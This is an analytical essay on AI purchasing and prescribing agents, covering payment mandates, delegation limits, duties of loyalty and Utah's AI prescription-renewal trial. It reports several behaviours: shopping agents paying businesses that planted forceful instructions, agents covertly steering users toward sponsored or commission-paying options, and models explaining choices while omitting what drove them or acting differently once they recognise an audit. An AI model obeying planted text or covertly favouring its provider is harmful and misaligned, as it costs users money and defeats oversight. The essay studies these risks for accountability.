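In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing a task into parts, so it requires clear boundaries and some basis for trust. How tight the boundaries should be depends on features of the task, including how reversible the result is and how easy it is to verify. A financial trade or a sent email calls for stricter limits than a draft.

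Suppose Ana asks her agent to arrange a trip to a hospital in another city for up to $600, with "somewhere quiet to stay, close to the hospital". Her agent gives the train to one specialist agent and the hotel to another. A sensible rule is that each hand-off may narrow the authority but never widen it. If Cₖ is the ceiling after k hand-offs, then

Cₖ₊₁ ≤ Cₖ

and the same goes for the list of payees and the expiry date. Although AP2 leaves hand-offs between agents for later, its records could support this rule, because the checker applies the limits of every open mandate in a chain to the final purchase.

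However, the rule does not cap total spending. If Ana's agent gives two specialists ceilings of $400 each, both are below $600, but together the specialists can spend $800. Somebody has to keep a running count of spending across the whole chain. AP2 already requires this when one agent spends a budget over several purchases, but keeping count is harder when two agents buy from different shops at once.

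When one agent delegates to another, the user's meaning is lost more easily than their money. Ana's agent might pass on "hotel, two nights, under $400", and the second agent might book a room above a nightclub across town. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that somebody carries out without questioning them. If the agents in a chain have wide zones, a small misunderstanding passes from each agent to the next, and each becomes "an unthinking router". They propose that agents learn to stop and query requests that are permitted but ambiguous. That would help, but it depends on a model's judgement, as Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent did, and each query that reaches the user takes some of their attention.

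A long chain can also make it hard to establish whose agent made the purchase. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity for agents that has four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a time-limited delegation from a responsible human. Agents would create their own identifiers instead of getting them from a central registry. The scheme is meant to stop threats such as an agent exceeding its budget or deadline, or an owner denying responsibility for what an agent did.

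Ramil and colleagues' proposal addresses the risk that a provider replaces the model behind an agent while the key stays the same, which a mandate bound only to a key does not cover. A user who signs a twelve-month mandate may have a different model spending the money before it expires. The proposed system would detect such a swap partly from changes in behaviour, which could be difficult if the agent's behaviour varies anyway. It would also name a responsible human without settling whether that person was at fault. If that human is always the user, the result is the same as under the US banks' terms, but better documented.

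### Poor choices inside valid limits

According to AP2's documentation, a manipulated agent may still make poor purchases, and the protocol is meant only to limit the damage. Suppose Ben's mandate allows any of three roofers and up to $3,000. The first to reply asks for $2,900. An hour later, another offers the same work for $2,300. If the agent has already accepted the first offer, Ben has paid $600 more than he needed to, even though every signature is valid. A lower limit would have helped, but to set one Ben would have needed to know what a roof repair should cost, which is partly what he wanted the agent to find out.

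Microsoft researchers found a strong tendency towards this mistake. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues simulated a market in which AI agents represented 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants and home-improvement contractors. The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, compared offers and paid. Because the researchers invented the customers' needs and the businesses' prices, they could compare each purchase with the best one available.

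The leading models came close to the best possible result when the search gave them ideal matches, but they did much worse as the market grew. All of them strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. Some businesses were also allowed to cheat, for example with fake credentials or planted instructions. When the planted text was forceful, some models, including GPT-4o, sent their payments to those businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted.

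In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues used a simulator called ACES to show an agent a mock shopping page of eight products and ask it to buy one. They shuffled the products' positions at random and varied the prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Because the placement was random, an agent that ignored position would choose each place equally often, or 12.5% of the time.

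All of the models favoured products in the top row, but they disagreed about which column was best. They tended to avoid products labelled "sponsored" and to prefer those the platform endorsed. They also preferred lower prices and higher ratings, some far more strongly than others. When a seller's own AI agent made small changes to a product's description, the product sometimes won a substantially larger share of sales.

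The logit model, a standard tool for describing choices, shows how much a small preference can matter. It gives each product a score u, and the chance that the buyer picks product i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σ exp(uⱼ)

where the sum covers all the products on the page. With eight identical products, each has a 12.5% chance. If the top-left position adds 0.5 to a score, an invented figure, that product's chance rises to about 19%. The seller gains half as many sales again without improving anything.

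Both experiments used models from 2025, which AI companies have since replaced with much more capable ones. The results are therefore poor estimates of how agents on sale in late 2026 behave, and newer models may well compare offers more thoroughly. Two of the findings should remain relevant for longer. The models in ACES favoured different columns, so replacing one model with another could move sales between shops even if prices and products stayed the same. Sellers can also rewrite their descriptions again once they learn what a new model tends to pick. Since 2025, AP2 has added support for purchases with no user present to notice a strange choice.

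A mandate might help a seller overcharge. AP2 keeps the price ceiling in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment processor, so a shop that processes its own payments learns the ceiling after the first sale. If the mandate allows monthly orders, the shop could raise the second month's price to just below that ceiling. A mandate also doesn't have to record whether the agent's provider earns a commission from the shop.

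### Whether the signature protects the user

The most serious objection to mandates is that they can turn a vague request into proof against the person who made it. AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The protocol has ready-made limits for price, seller, dates and item numbers, but none for "close to the main stage", so the agent has to translate those words into a list of acceptable tickets, which the user signs. If the list includes seats in row 60 and the agent buys them, the record shows that the user approved them.

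Without a mandate, the same user could tell the card issuer that the agent had misunderstood, and the seller would have little evidence to offer in reply. AP2 is meant to supply "non-repudiable" proof, which the signer cannot later disown, and sellers want it because it helps them defeat chargebacks. So when an agent misreads a request but stays within the limits, the mandate strengthens the seller's case against the user.

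Under AP2, the agent must repeat back what it thinks the user wants, and the user must approve that version before the agent can buy anything on its own. A seller that is unsure what the user wants can require the user to return and confirm. If the agent pays $1,200 or buys tickets that are not on the list, the user can prove it with the record. The mandate is only evidence, and the card networks decide who pays.

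The third answer is the best. It would matter even more if the law adopted the view of a New York enforcement attorney on the Clearing House panel, who said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, because a user cannot prove that it did without a record of those instructions. The first answer depends on how carefully people read. They might read mandates with some care, since a mandate resembles a plan more than a single command, and Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single commands. But even a careful reader may not know where row 60 is. The second answer relies on a seller to interrupt its own sale, which it has little reason to do unless it expects a refund claim.

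How much a user gives up by signing a mandate depends on how they pay. Customers who pay by debit card or bank transfer already bear the loss when an agent with their login makes a mistake, so they lose little by signing and gain a record of the limits. Credit card customers have more to lose because they start with stronger rights to dispute a charge. Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. That protection could cover mistakes that a mandate allows.

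Adding the user's own words to the signed record would answer much of the objection. The checkout mandate has no standard field for them, partly to keep conversations private from sellers, but AP2 already lets a signed record contain parts that stay hidden until somebody needs to see them. If the words "close to the main stage" were one of those parts, whoever decided the dispute could compare them with the list that included row 60. The seller could still show that it had delivered what the mandate allowed, and the user could show that the agent had drafted the mandate badly, which would direct the claim to the agent's provider.

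## Two profitable defaults: Schwab's cash holdings and Practice Fusion's pain alerts

A user who signs a mandate may still not know that the agent's provider earns a commission from the shop. US authorities dealt with similar hidden financial interests before AI agents existed. The broker Charles Schwab kept part of its clients' savings in cash that its own bank lent out, and the health-records company Practice Fusion took money from an opioid maker to design alerts for doctors. Each company paid more than $100 million, and both cases relied heavily on internal records. An AI agent that learned in training to favour its provider might leave no such record. Some researchers and consumer advocates therefore want the companies behind agents to owe users a duty of loyalty.

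### Why people keep what somebody else chose

A default can influence a decision in three ways. Changing it takes effort, people may read it as advice from whoever set it, and they judge the alternatives against it. Suppose an employer enrols everyone in a pension at 3% of salary. An employee who wants 6% has to fill in a form, may assume the employer thinks 3% is about right, and will probably see the change as losing another 3% of pay.

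Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared people who got an option unless they declined it with people who got it only if they asked. Preselecting the option raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The results varied widely, with ten showing no clear effect and two showing lower uptake.

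Two coders also rated how strongly each study involved the three mechanisms. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo, but the effort of switching made no clear difference, perhaps because few of the studies made switching hard. Outside the laboratory it can be very hard. Chile, for example, came to require a notarised statement from anyone who did not want to be an organ donor. The recommendation result matters more for AI agents, because people use an agent partly for its judgement and so have reason to treat its choices as advice.

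The average of 0.68 may be too high. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a larger collection of studies on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Correcting for journals' preference for positive results reduced the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, so the question remained open. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked for the same bias by another method and concluded that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature.

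A randomised trial avoids much of this dispute. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, studied 36 clinics and emergency departments in the Bronx, with 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients. At half the sites, the records software began filling in 10 tablets for every new opioid prescription, instead of the usual 30 tablets or a blank field. Prescribers could still type any number.

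At those sites, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%. It also rose at the other sites, from 28.4% to 36.0%, because prescribing was changing anyway. After adjustment, the new default accounted for 7.6 percentage points of the rise and for 2.1 fewer tablets per prescription. Without a comparison group, the default would have appeared to account for the full 15.8-point rise. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that prescribing fell at one emergency department after it removed a preset quantity, but the study had no comparison group.

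Two tablets is a small change for one patient, but it comes to about 13,000 tablets across the 6,163 patients who got a new prescription at the sites with the lower default. Whoever sets a default can therefore gain or prevent a great deal without changing most individual decisions.

### Schwab's cash

In 2015 Schwab launched Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser: software that asks clients about their goals and risk tolerance, then invests for them. Schwab advertised that it charged no advisory fees and no hidden fees. Every portfolio held between 6% and just under 30% in cash, depending on the client's risk level. Clients could reduce the cash by accepting more risk but could not eliminate it, so this preset was harder to avoid than the tablet count in the Bronx.

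According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announcement *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held. Its own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director, said the amount "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

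The yearly cost to a client is

cost = A × x × (r − c)

where A is the size of the account, x the extra share in cash, r the return on the investments that the cash replaced, and c the interest on the cash. Take a $100,000 account with 10% extra cash, and suppose that the investments return 6% and the cash pays 1%. The client has $10,000 in the wrong place and loses 5% of it, or $500 in the first year. If both rates hold and the client leaves the money alone for ten years, the gap grows to about $6,900. Meanwhile, if the bank lends the $10,000 at 3%, it earns $200 a year.

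Part of the 5-point gap is compensation for taking more risk. Compared with a safe bond paying 3%, the cash costs the client $200 a year. In a year when the investments fall by 10%, the cash saves the client $1,100. The client's statement shows none of these amounts, only a somewhat lower balance that looks the same as the result of an ordinary poor year.

Schwab settled for $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. It had to give up about $52 million in profit and interest and pay a $135 million penalty, all of which was to go to harmed clients. In *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*, the company defended cash as a key part of any sound investment strategy. That view is reasonable, and many advisers hold some cash, but it does not explain why Schwab did not disclose how it earned money from the cash.

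The terms the SEC announced did not require Schwab to hold less cash. Schwab now discloses that it earns income from the cash and that the cash lowers performance under "certain market conditions", which is milder than the SEC's wording, "most". A rule that only requires disclosure can leave a profitable default in place.

Schwab clients filed their own class action alleging up to $500 million in missed gains, but a federal judge initially dismissed it, InvestmentNews reported in June 2022. She held that a statute limiting securities class actions prevented the court from hearing the case, so she did not decide whether the clients had lost the money.

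### Practice Fusion's alerts

Practice Fusion gave doctors its records software for free and earned money partly from drug companies, which paid it to build alerts into the software. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company admitted was accurate, describes how it sold an alert programme to a maker of extended-release opioids. These drugs release their dose slowly, are highly addictive and suit only some patients with severe, continuous pain. The statement calls the buyer "Pharma Co. X", and the department's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty* identifies it as Purdue Pharma.

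Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in 2013 and at first considered screening patients for a history of substance abuse, but they dropped the idea. In March 2015 a Practice Fusion salesman wrote to colleagues that doctors had become hesitant about high doses and that the average dose of Purdue's leading opioid was falling. A colleague estimated that an alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. He told the others to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

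Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for the alerts and $144,600 for a study of past prescribing, and its marketing staff helped with the design. The contract took effect in March 2016 and stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of Purdue's products.

The software showed three alerts in turn. The first prompted the doctor to record a pain score from zero to ten. The second suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain if the patient had two scores of four or more within three months, or a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third called for a treatment plan and offered a menu of nine entries, including physical therapy, surgery and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)".

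The menu preselected nothing, so it was a weaker default than a filled-in tablet count. But Practice Fusion chose when the alert interrupted doctors and what it showed them. Doctors could reasonably have taken the list for medical guidance, yet it presented extended-release opioids and safer treatments as equal options, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. In March 2016, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had published guidelines that advised starting with short-acting drugs if a patient needed opioids at all. Staff at both companies read the guidelines and did not follow them. According to Mann (2020), a radio report for NPR, the federal prosecutor in Vermont said that Purdue had also rejected a plan to put addiction warnings in the alerts.

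The alerts ran from July 2016 until the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Doctors who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. This comparison is weaker evidence than the Bronx trial, because doctors who treat more pain would both see more alerts and prescribe more opioids. If the sales forecast was right, the programme gained about one patient for every 83,000 alerts, too few for any doctor to notice within one practice.

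The companies had evidence that the drugs were doing poorly. At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescriptions were shifting towards extended-release opioids and that only 39% of patients on them had less pain, the lowest share for any treatment it had analysed. The finding was a reason to review the alerts, even though those patients may have been in worse pain to begin with. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme. The materials Practice Fusion then sent for legal review did not explain the programme's commercial purpose, and the alerts continued for more than two years.

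Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with violating the Anti-Kickback Statute and conspiring to do so. The statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully take payment for recommending or arranging the purchase of anything that a federal health programme may pay for. Prosecutors deferred the case on conditions, including that an independent body approve any future sponsored alert. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* puts the criminal fine and forfeiture at just over $26 million. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, which also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts and allegations that the company had cheated to get its software certified. EHRIntelligence later reported a further $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension of the deferral agreement.

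### How the two cases differ

| | Schwab | Practice Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Who gained | Schwab, through its own bank | Practice Fusion, from Purdue's payment, and Purdue, from sales |
| Who could override the software | The client, only by taking more risk or leaving | The doctor, at every visit |
| What made it unlawful | Misleading clients about the cash | Taking payment to promote drugs that federal programmes buy |
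| What the internal records contained | Analyses showing that the cash lowered returns | Emails, a sales forecast and a contract |

The Schwab subsidiaries were investment advisers, so they owed their clients a duty of loyalty. The duty did not prevent nearly four years of misleading statements, but it made the case easier to bring. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that the SEC can act against an adviser who hides a conflict of interest, even if the SEC does not prove that the adviser meant to harm anyone.

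Practice Fusion owed patients no such duty. The criminal case required proof of a knowing exchange, and the Anti-Kickback Statute applied only because federal programmes paid for some of the prescriptions. The records were also hard to get. The Department of Justice gave the company no credit for voluntary disclosure because the company had not revealed the scheme even after receiving formal requests for documents about Purdue. A former sales executive pleaded guilty to obstruction, and the settlement required the company to publish its records online.

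### What would prove a tilt that comes from training

Companies that offer AI assistants now have similar commercial interests. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google includes advertisements in its AI search summaries by default, Microsoft places them in Copilot, and Meta's assistant helps users find products. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that Amazon does not tell users how its shopping agent weighs Amazon's own products against others. A labelled advertisement beside an answer gives the company a reason to bias the answer, though it does not prove that the answer is biased.

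Bias in an agent's recommendations is easiest to prove when it comes from a written instruction. A company that builds on a model can start every conversation with a system prompt, which the user never sees. In an experiment on 23 models, a gentle instruction in the system prompt led most of them to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and also tested requests that a user could add. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations to about 2% of their former rate on the open-source models and to zero on OpenAI's. This helps users who read the comparison before choosing, but not those whose agents book the flight without asking. A court could still order the company to produce the system prompt.

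Training leaves no such sentence to find, because it adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model's outputs score well on some measure. If a travel company rewards its agent for completed bookings, and the hotels that pay the company commission happen to have the simplest booking forms, the agent could learn to prefer those hotels even though nobody at the company wanted it to. Asking the agent for its reasons would not settle whether it had learned this preference. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) cites experiments in which a model's explanation of its answer left out the feature that had influenced the answer.

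Some documents would still exist, because the company chose the measure it trained on and probably tested several versions before release. If it tracked commission per booking and launched the version that earned the most, the test results would be evidence much like Practice Fusion's sales forecast. If it never measured commission, an investigator would have to test the agent's behaviour.

In such a test, an auditor could write descriptions of pairs of hotels and assign the names at random, so that the chain paying commission has the better offer exactly half the time. An agent that ignores the name will pick the chain in about 50% of trials, and over 10,000 trials that share would rarely exceed 51% by chance. If the agent picks the chain 58% of the time, the name is affecting its choices. The shopping experiments that shuffled products around a page used the same principle.

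But the chain may have a good reputation, which the model learned from public reviews. The auditor can check by running the same trials on agents whose providers earn nothing from the chain. If those agents pick it 55% of the time, reputation could explain five of the eight points and the commission at most three. With 10,000 trials for each agent, a three-point difference is about four times the typical error from chance. The Bronx trial made the same kind of comparison, using sites with the old default to estimate how much prescribing would have changed anyway.

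If each of those three bookings in every hundred costs the user an extra $40, the average loss is $1.20 per booking. Someone who travels five times a year would lose an average of $6, too little to sue over, but users would lose $12 million across ten million bookings.

The test could mislead because the comparison agents may have learned from similar data or have sponsors of their own, and a model might behave differently if it recognises the trials as a test. Auditors should therefore check real bookings too. The test also cannot show why the tilt exists. Cheong and colleagues point out that without internal logs, carelessness, recklessness and a deliberate trade-off can look identical from outside.

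They suggest that courts could shift the burden of proof when the defendant controls the evidence. Once an audit had found that an agent favoured paying partners, the provider would have to show an innocent cause. They also want companies to record who shaped an agent at each stage and to log each time a provider's rule or incentive overrides the user's goal. Such logs would work well for system prompts but less well for a trained preference, because there is no identifiable override at the moment of choice.

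### The proposed duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would make the provider's motive less important. Under a law like the Anti-Kickback Statute, the government has to prove that somebody knowingly sold influence, whereas a company could breach a duty of loyalty if it had an undisclosed interest and its agent favoured that interest over the user's.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting with healthcare and finance. The duty would apply only while an agent acts on a user's behalf, and only to the task the user delegated. They propose at least four obligations. The tests in the right-hand column are examples of how an outsider could check each one.

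| Obligation | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent | Compare the disclosures with contracts and commission payments |
| Do not steer users towards the company's own or its partners' products in ways that materially undermine their interests | Assign the product names at random, as in the hotel trials |
| Use data from the task only for the task, unless the user gives informed consent to more | Give the agent an email address used nowhere else and see who writes to it |
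| Obtain consent before certain high-stakes actions | Check the log for an approval, and whether the request showed what mattered |

The first obligation is weak without the second, because disclosure did not make the chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment less persuasive. The fourth also needs support from the others, given how often Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

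Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* focuses on the organisation that runs an agent rather than on statute. The non-profit product tester treats the agent and the organisation as one system, and argues that the system can be loyal only if the organisation is trustworthy. It calls for guarantees about the organisation's governing rules, its handling of data, its control over the agent, the agent's dealings with other agents, and identity and payments. A non-profit that took no commissions would have no financial reason to bias its agent, although it would need another source of money. It would also probably build on a commercial company's model, which might have its own bias.

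### Objections to the duty

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot meet the duties of a legal agent. The threat of liability cannot deter software, which has nothing to lose. Software also takes direction from the company that trained the model, the one that runs it, the one that built the product, and the user. Undivided loyalty to the user could be dangerous, because an agent that put its user above every rule would help with crimes. The agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list was loyal to its user in a narrow sense.

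This is a good argument against assigning the duty to software, which Genasci Smith and colleagues also reject. But if companies owe the duty, it is hard to decide which ones. Suppose a travel company builds its agent on another firm's model and the agent favours one hotel chain. The travel company could be answerable to the user, since it chose the model and could have run the hotel trials, and then claim against the model's maker if the model was at fault. Cheong and colleagues themselves cite the Investment Advisers Act as a law that divides duties among several firms. Both groups want companies to bear responsibility. They differ more over whether agency law is a usable template, and Cheong and colleagues would have companies say plainly, for now, that their agents are not bound by a duty of loyalty.

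Critics also call such duties vague. A request for "a nice hotel near the station" has no single best answer, and a judge cannot say which of forty rooms a loyal agent would have booked. A judge could more easily decide whether the company stood to gain from the choice, whether the user knew that, and whether the agent would have chosen differently without that gain. Schwab's cash holdings would have been an easy case by this standard. It would be harder to judge a Google agent that opens Google Maps, since the map may work better with the agent. The phrase "materially undermine" leaves such cases to the courts, and companies would face some years of uncertainty.

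In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that online platforms face a related conflict because their directors also owe duties to shareholders. If a platform earns its money by steering users, loyalty to either group harms the other. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that healthcare and finance already manage such conflicts, though the Schwab case shows that they do not always manage them well.

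The objection about cost is harder to assess, because Genasci Smith and colleagues give no estimate. Running ten thousand simulated bookings should be cheap for a large company, so the greater expense is probably lost income. Schwab charged no advisory fee and Practice Fusion charged doctors nothing, and income from the hidden interests helped to pay for both services. A provider that could not steer its users would have to charge them, show labelled advertisements or find other revenue. With the same 10% of extra cash and 5-point gap, a client with $5,000 at Schwab would lose $25 a year, and some clients might knowingly prefer that to a fee. A duty that let users agree to a clearly stated cost would preserve that choice.

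Enforcement could not depend on users, because they would rarely know that an agent had steered them or lose enough to sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would require providers to register with the FTC and forbid agents to benefit the provider at the user's expense. Registration would give the FTC a list of agents, which it could test for bias toward their providers without waiting for a company to hand over its emails.

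## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Practice Fusion's alerts influenced doctors, but a doctor still made every prescribing decision. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI agent may eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor's review. Doctronic, which makes the agent, gives free health advice by chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. Seven months into the trial, doctors were still checking every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The results therefore show how often doctors agree with the AI, but they provide very little evidence about what happens to patients when nobody checks its renewals.

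### The rules Utah set aside

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah could make an exception to its own rules through its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024. The office and the agency that regulates an industry can together suspend state rules for one company for a limited time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement ran for twelve months, and any extension required a new decision by the office.

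Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to treat Doctronic's renewals as unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the contract. It relaxed some telehealth rules, so the AI does not have to provide the medical record that a human telehealth provider must make available. It also promised not to discipline doctors for AI prescriptions issued under their names, provided they do not deal with the patient directly. The contract does not change federal law, privacy law or patients' right to sue.

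The protection for doctors is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the licensing standards for the responsible professionals as "untouched". The standards still exist, but the division has agreed not to enforce them against a doctor who relies on the AI in this way.

The original list has 192 drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamin C. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory tests. Despite the last exclusion, the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set by blood test, and spironolactone, a heart drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The state later removed butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug.

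### How a patient gets a renewal

Suppose Omar, a 68-year-old patient, wants to renew his spironolactone prescription. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), he confirms that he is in Utah, names the drug and a pharmacy, uploads his ID and a selfie, and pays $4. Under the contract, he also photographs the bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and looks him up in Surescripts, a national network of prescription and pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.

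The AI then asks what Omar takes the drug for, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects, allergies or new illnesses. It checks his other medicines for interactions and asks whether he has had the right laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a drug or change a dose. It must call in a doctor if the answers conflict, the case is too complex or the drug may be causing harm.

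Omar can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI generated the prescription and can send it to one of Doctronic's doctors. After a limited number of renewals, Omar must see a clinician in person or by video.

The AI's main weakness is that it may not have Omar's health record. Suppose a hospital stopped his spironolactone last month after a bad potassium result. The old prescription can still look active in Surescripts, and if Omar says nothing has changed, the AI has no sign of the problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes this gap and acknowledges that the missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the trial covers.

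The office decided against requiring access to records, partly because an estimated 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and ask those who decline why. It argued that telehealth companies and busy clinics already renew prescriptions with little information, as do pharmacists in emergencies. The comparison is fair for a clinic where a covering doctor clears a queue of requests, but weaker for pharmacists. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that pharmacists can measure the blood pressure of somebody renewing lisinopril and the AI cannot.

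### What 250 clean reviews would prove

The contract reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Which renewals doctors check | What the check can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All, for the first 250 patients, before the pharmacy receives them | Stop a bad renewal |
| 2 | All, for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | Correct it, perhaps after the patient has taken some doses |
| 3 | A monthly sample of 5–10% | Reveal a pattern, though most individual errors go unseen |

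The office has since tightened the first step by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, plus the office's approval, before that group moves to phase 2. Under the old rule, 250 patients on blood pressure pills could have ended advance review for blood thinners. But the groups may still be broad. If they follow the classes in the contract's drug list, aspirin counts towards the same 250 as apixaban, a much riskier blood thinner.

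Suppose doctors find no serious errors in 250 renewals. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.2%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of clean reviews.

| Clean reviews | Upper 95% bound on the error rate | Errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
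|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | About 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | About 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 10 |

Finding no serious errors in 250 reviews is good evidence that the AI does not make them often. If it made one in every 50 renewals, it would have less than a 1% chance of passing all 250 reviews. But if it made one in every 1,000, it would have a 78% chance of passing, and would make about 100 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The AI's true error rate may be far below the upper bound, but 250 reviews are too few to show that.

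The calculation also assumes that the reviewing doctors catch every error and that the system stays the same. If the doctors catch only half the errors, the bound doubles to 2.4%, and approval fatigue could raise it further. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar whom the state lists among its advisers, warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after approval without the same scrutiny. If Doctronic alters its model after the 250th review, the doctors will have checked the output of a system that is no longer in use.

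Sampling in phase 3 would be a poor way to find rare errors. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes ten serious errors. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about 65%. Patients and pharmacists would have to report most of the rest, but a patient who ends up in hospital may not connect the illness with a renewal two months earlier.

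### The results so far

In May, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* calls the sample small. The table converts the published percentages into outcomes per 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| The AI recommended renewal, and only a second doctor agreed | 43 |
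| The AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| The AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought this was right | 193 |
| The AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought this overcautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97%. The higher figure is biased in the AI's favor because second doctors reviewed only cases in which the first had asked for more information, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fair comparison would require second doctors to also review some of the renewals that the first had approved.

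For Utah's newer trials of AI that starts treatment, the office requires at least 95% agreement before review can loosen. Doctronic would fail that test with the 91% figure and pass it with the 97% figure. Doctronic's own published contract lists agreement as a measure but sets no minimum.

Agreement has a more serious limitation as evidence of safety, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If Omar never mentioned his hospital stay, a careful doctor reading his answers would approve the spironolactone too, and the case would count as a success. Finding such errors would require comparing the renewals with patients' full records or following what happened to the patients.

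Most of the disagreements were probably mild. A doctor might disagree only because they want a recent blood test, for example, and Doctronic rated the disagreements it had analysed after about three months as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's page on the trial, also states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then. But Doctronic's own doctors supplied the review data, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

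Outside security testers also found possible weaknesses that an attacker might exploit. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users much less likely, and that hard limits prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

Doctronic had better figures when it applied, but they came from a study of a different task, which compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans matched in 99.2%. When the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's 36.1% of the time. The company's two founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote the study. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the results impressed the state. They are some evidence that the AI can interpret new symptoms, but a renewal depends more on noticing when an existing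 treatment is no longer right.

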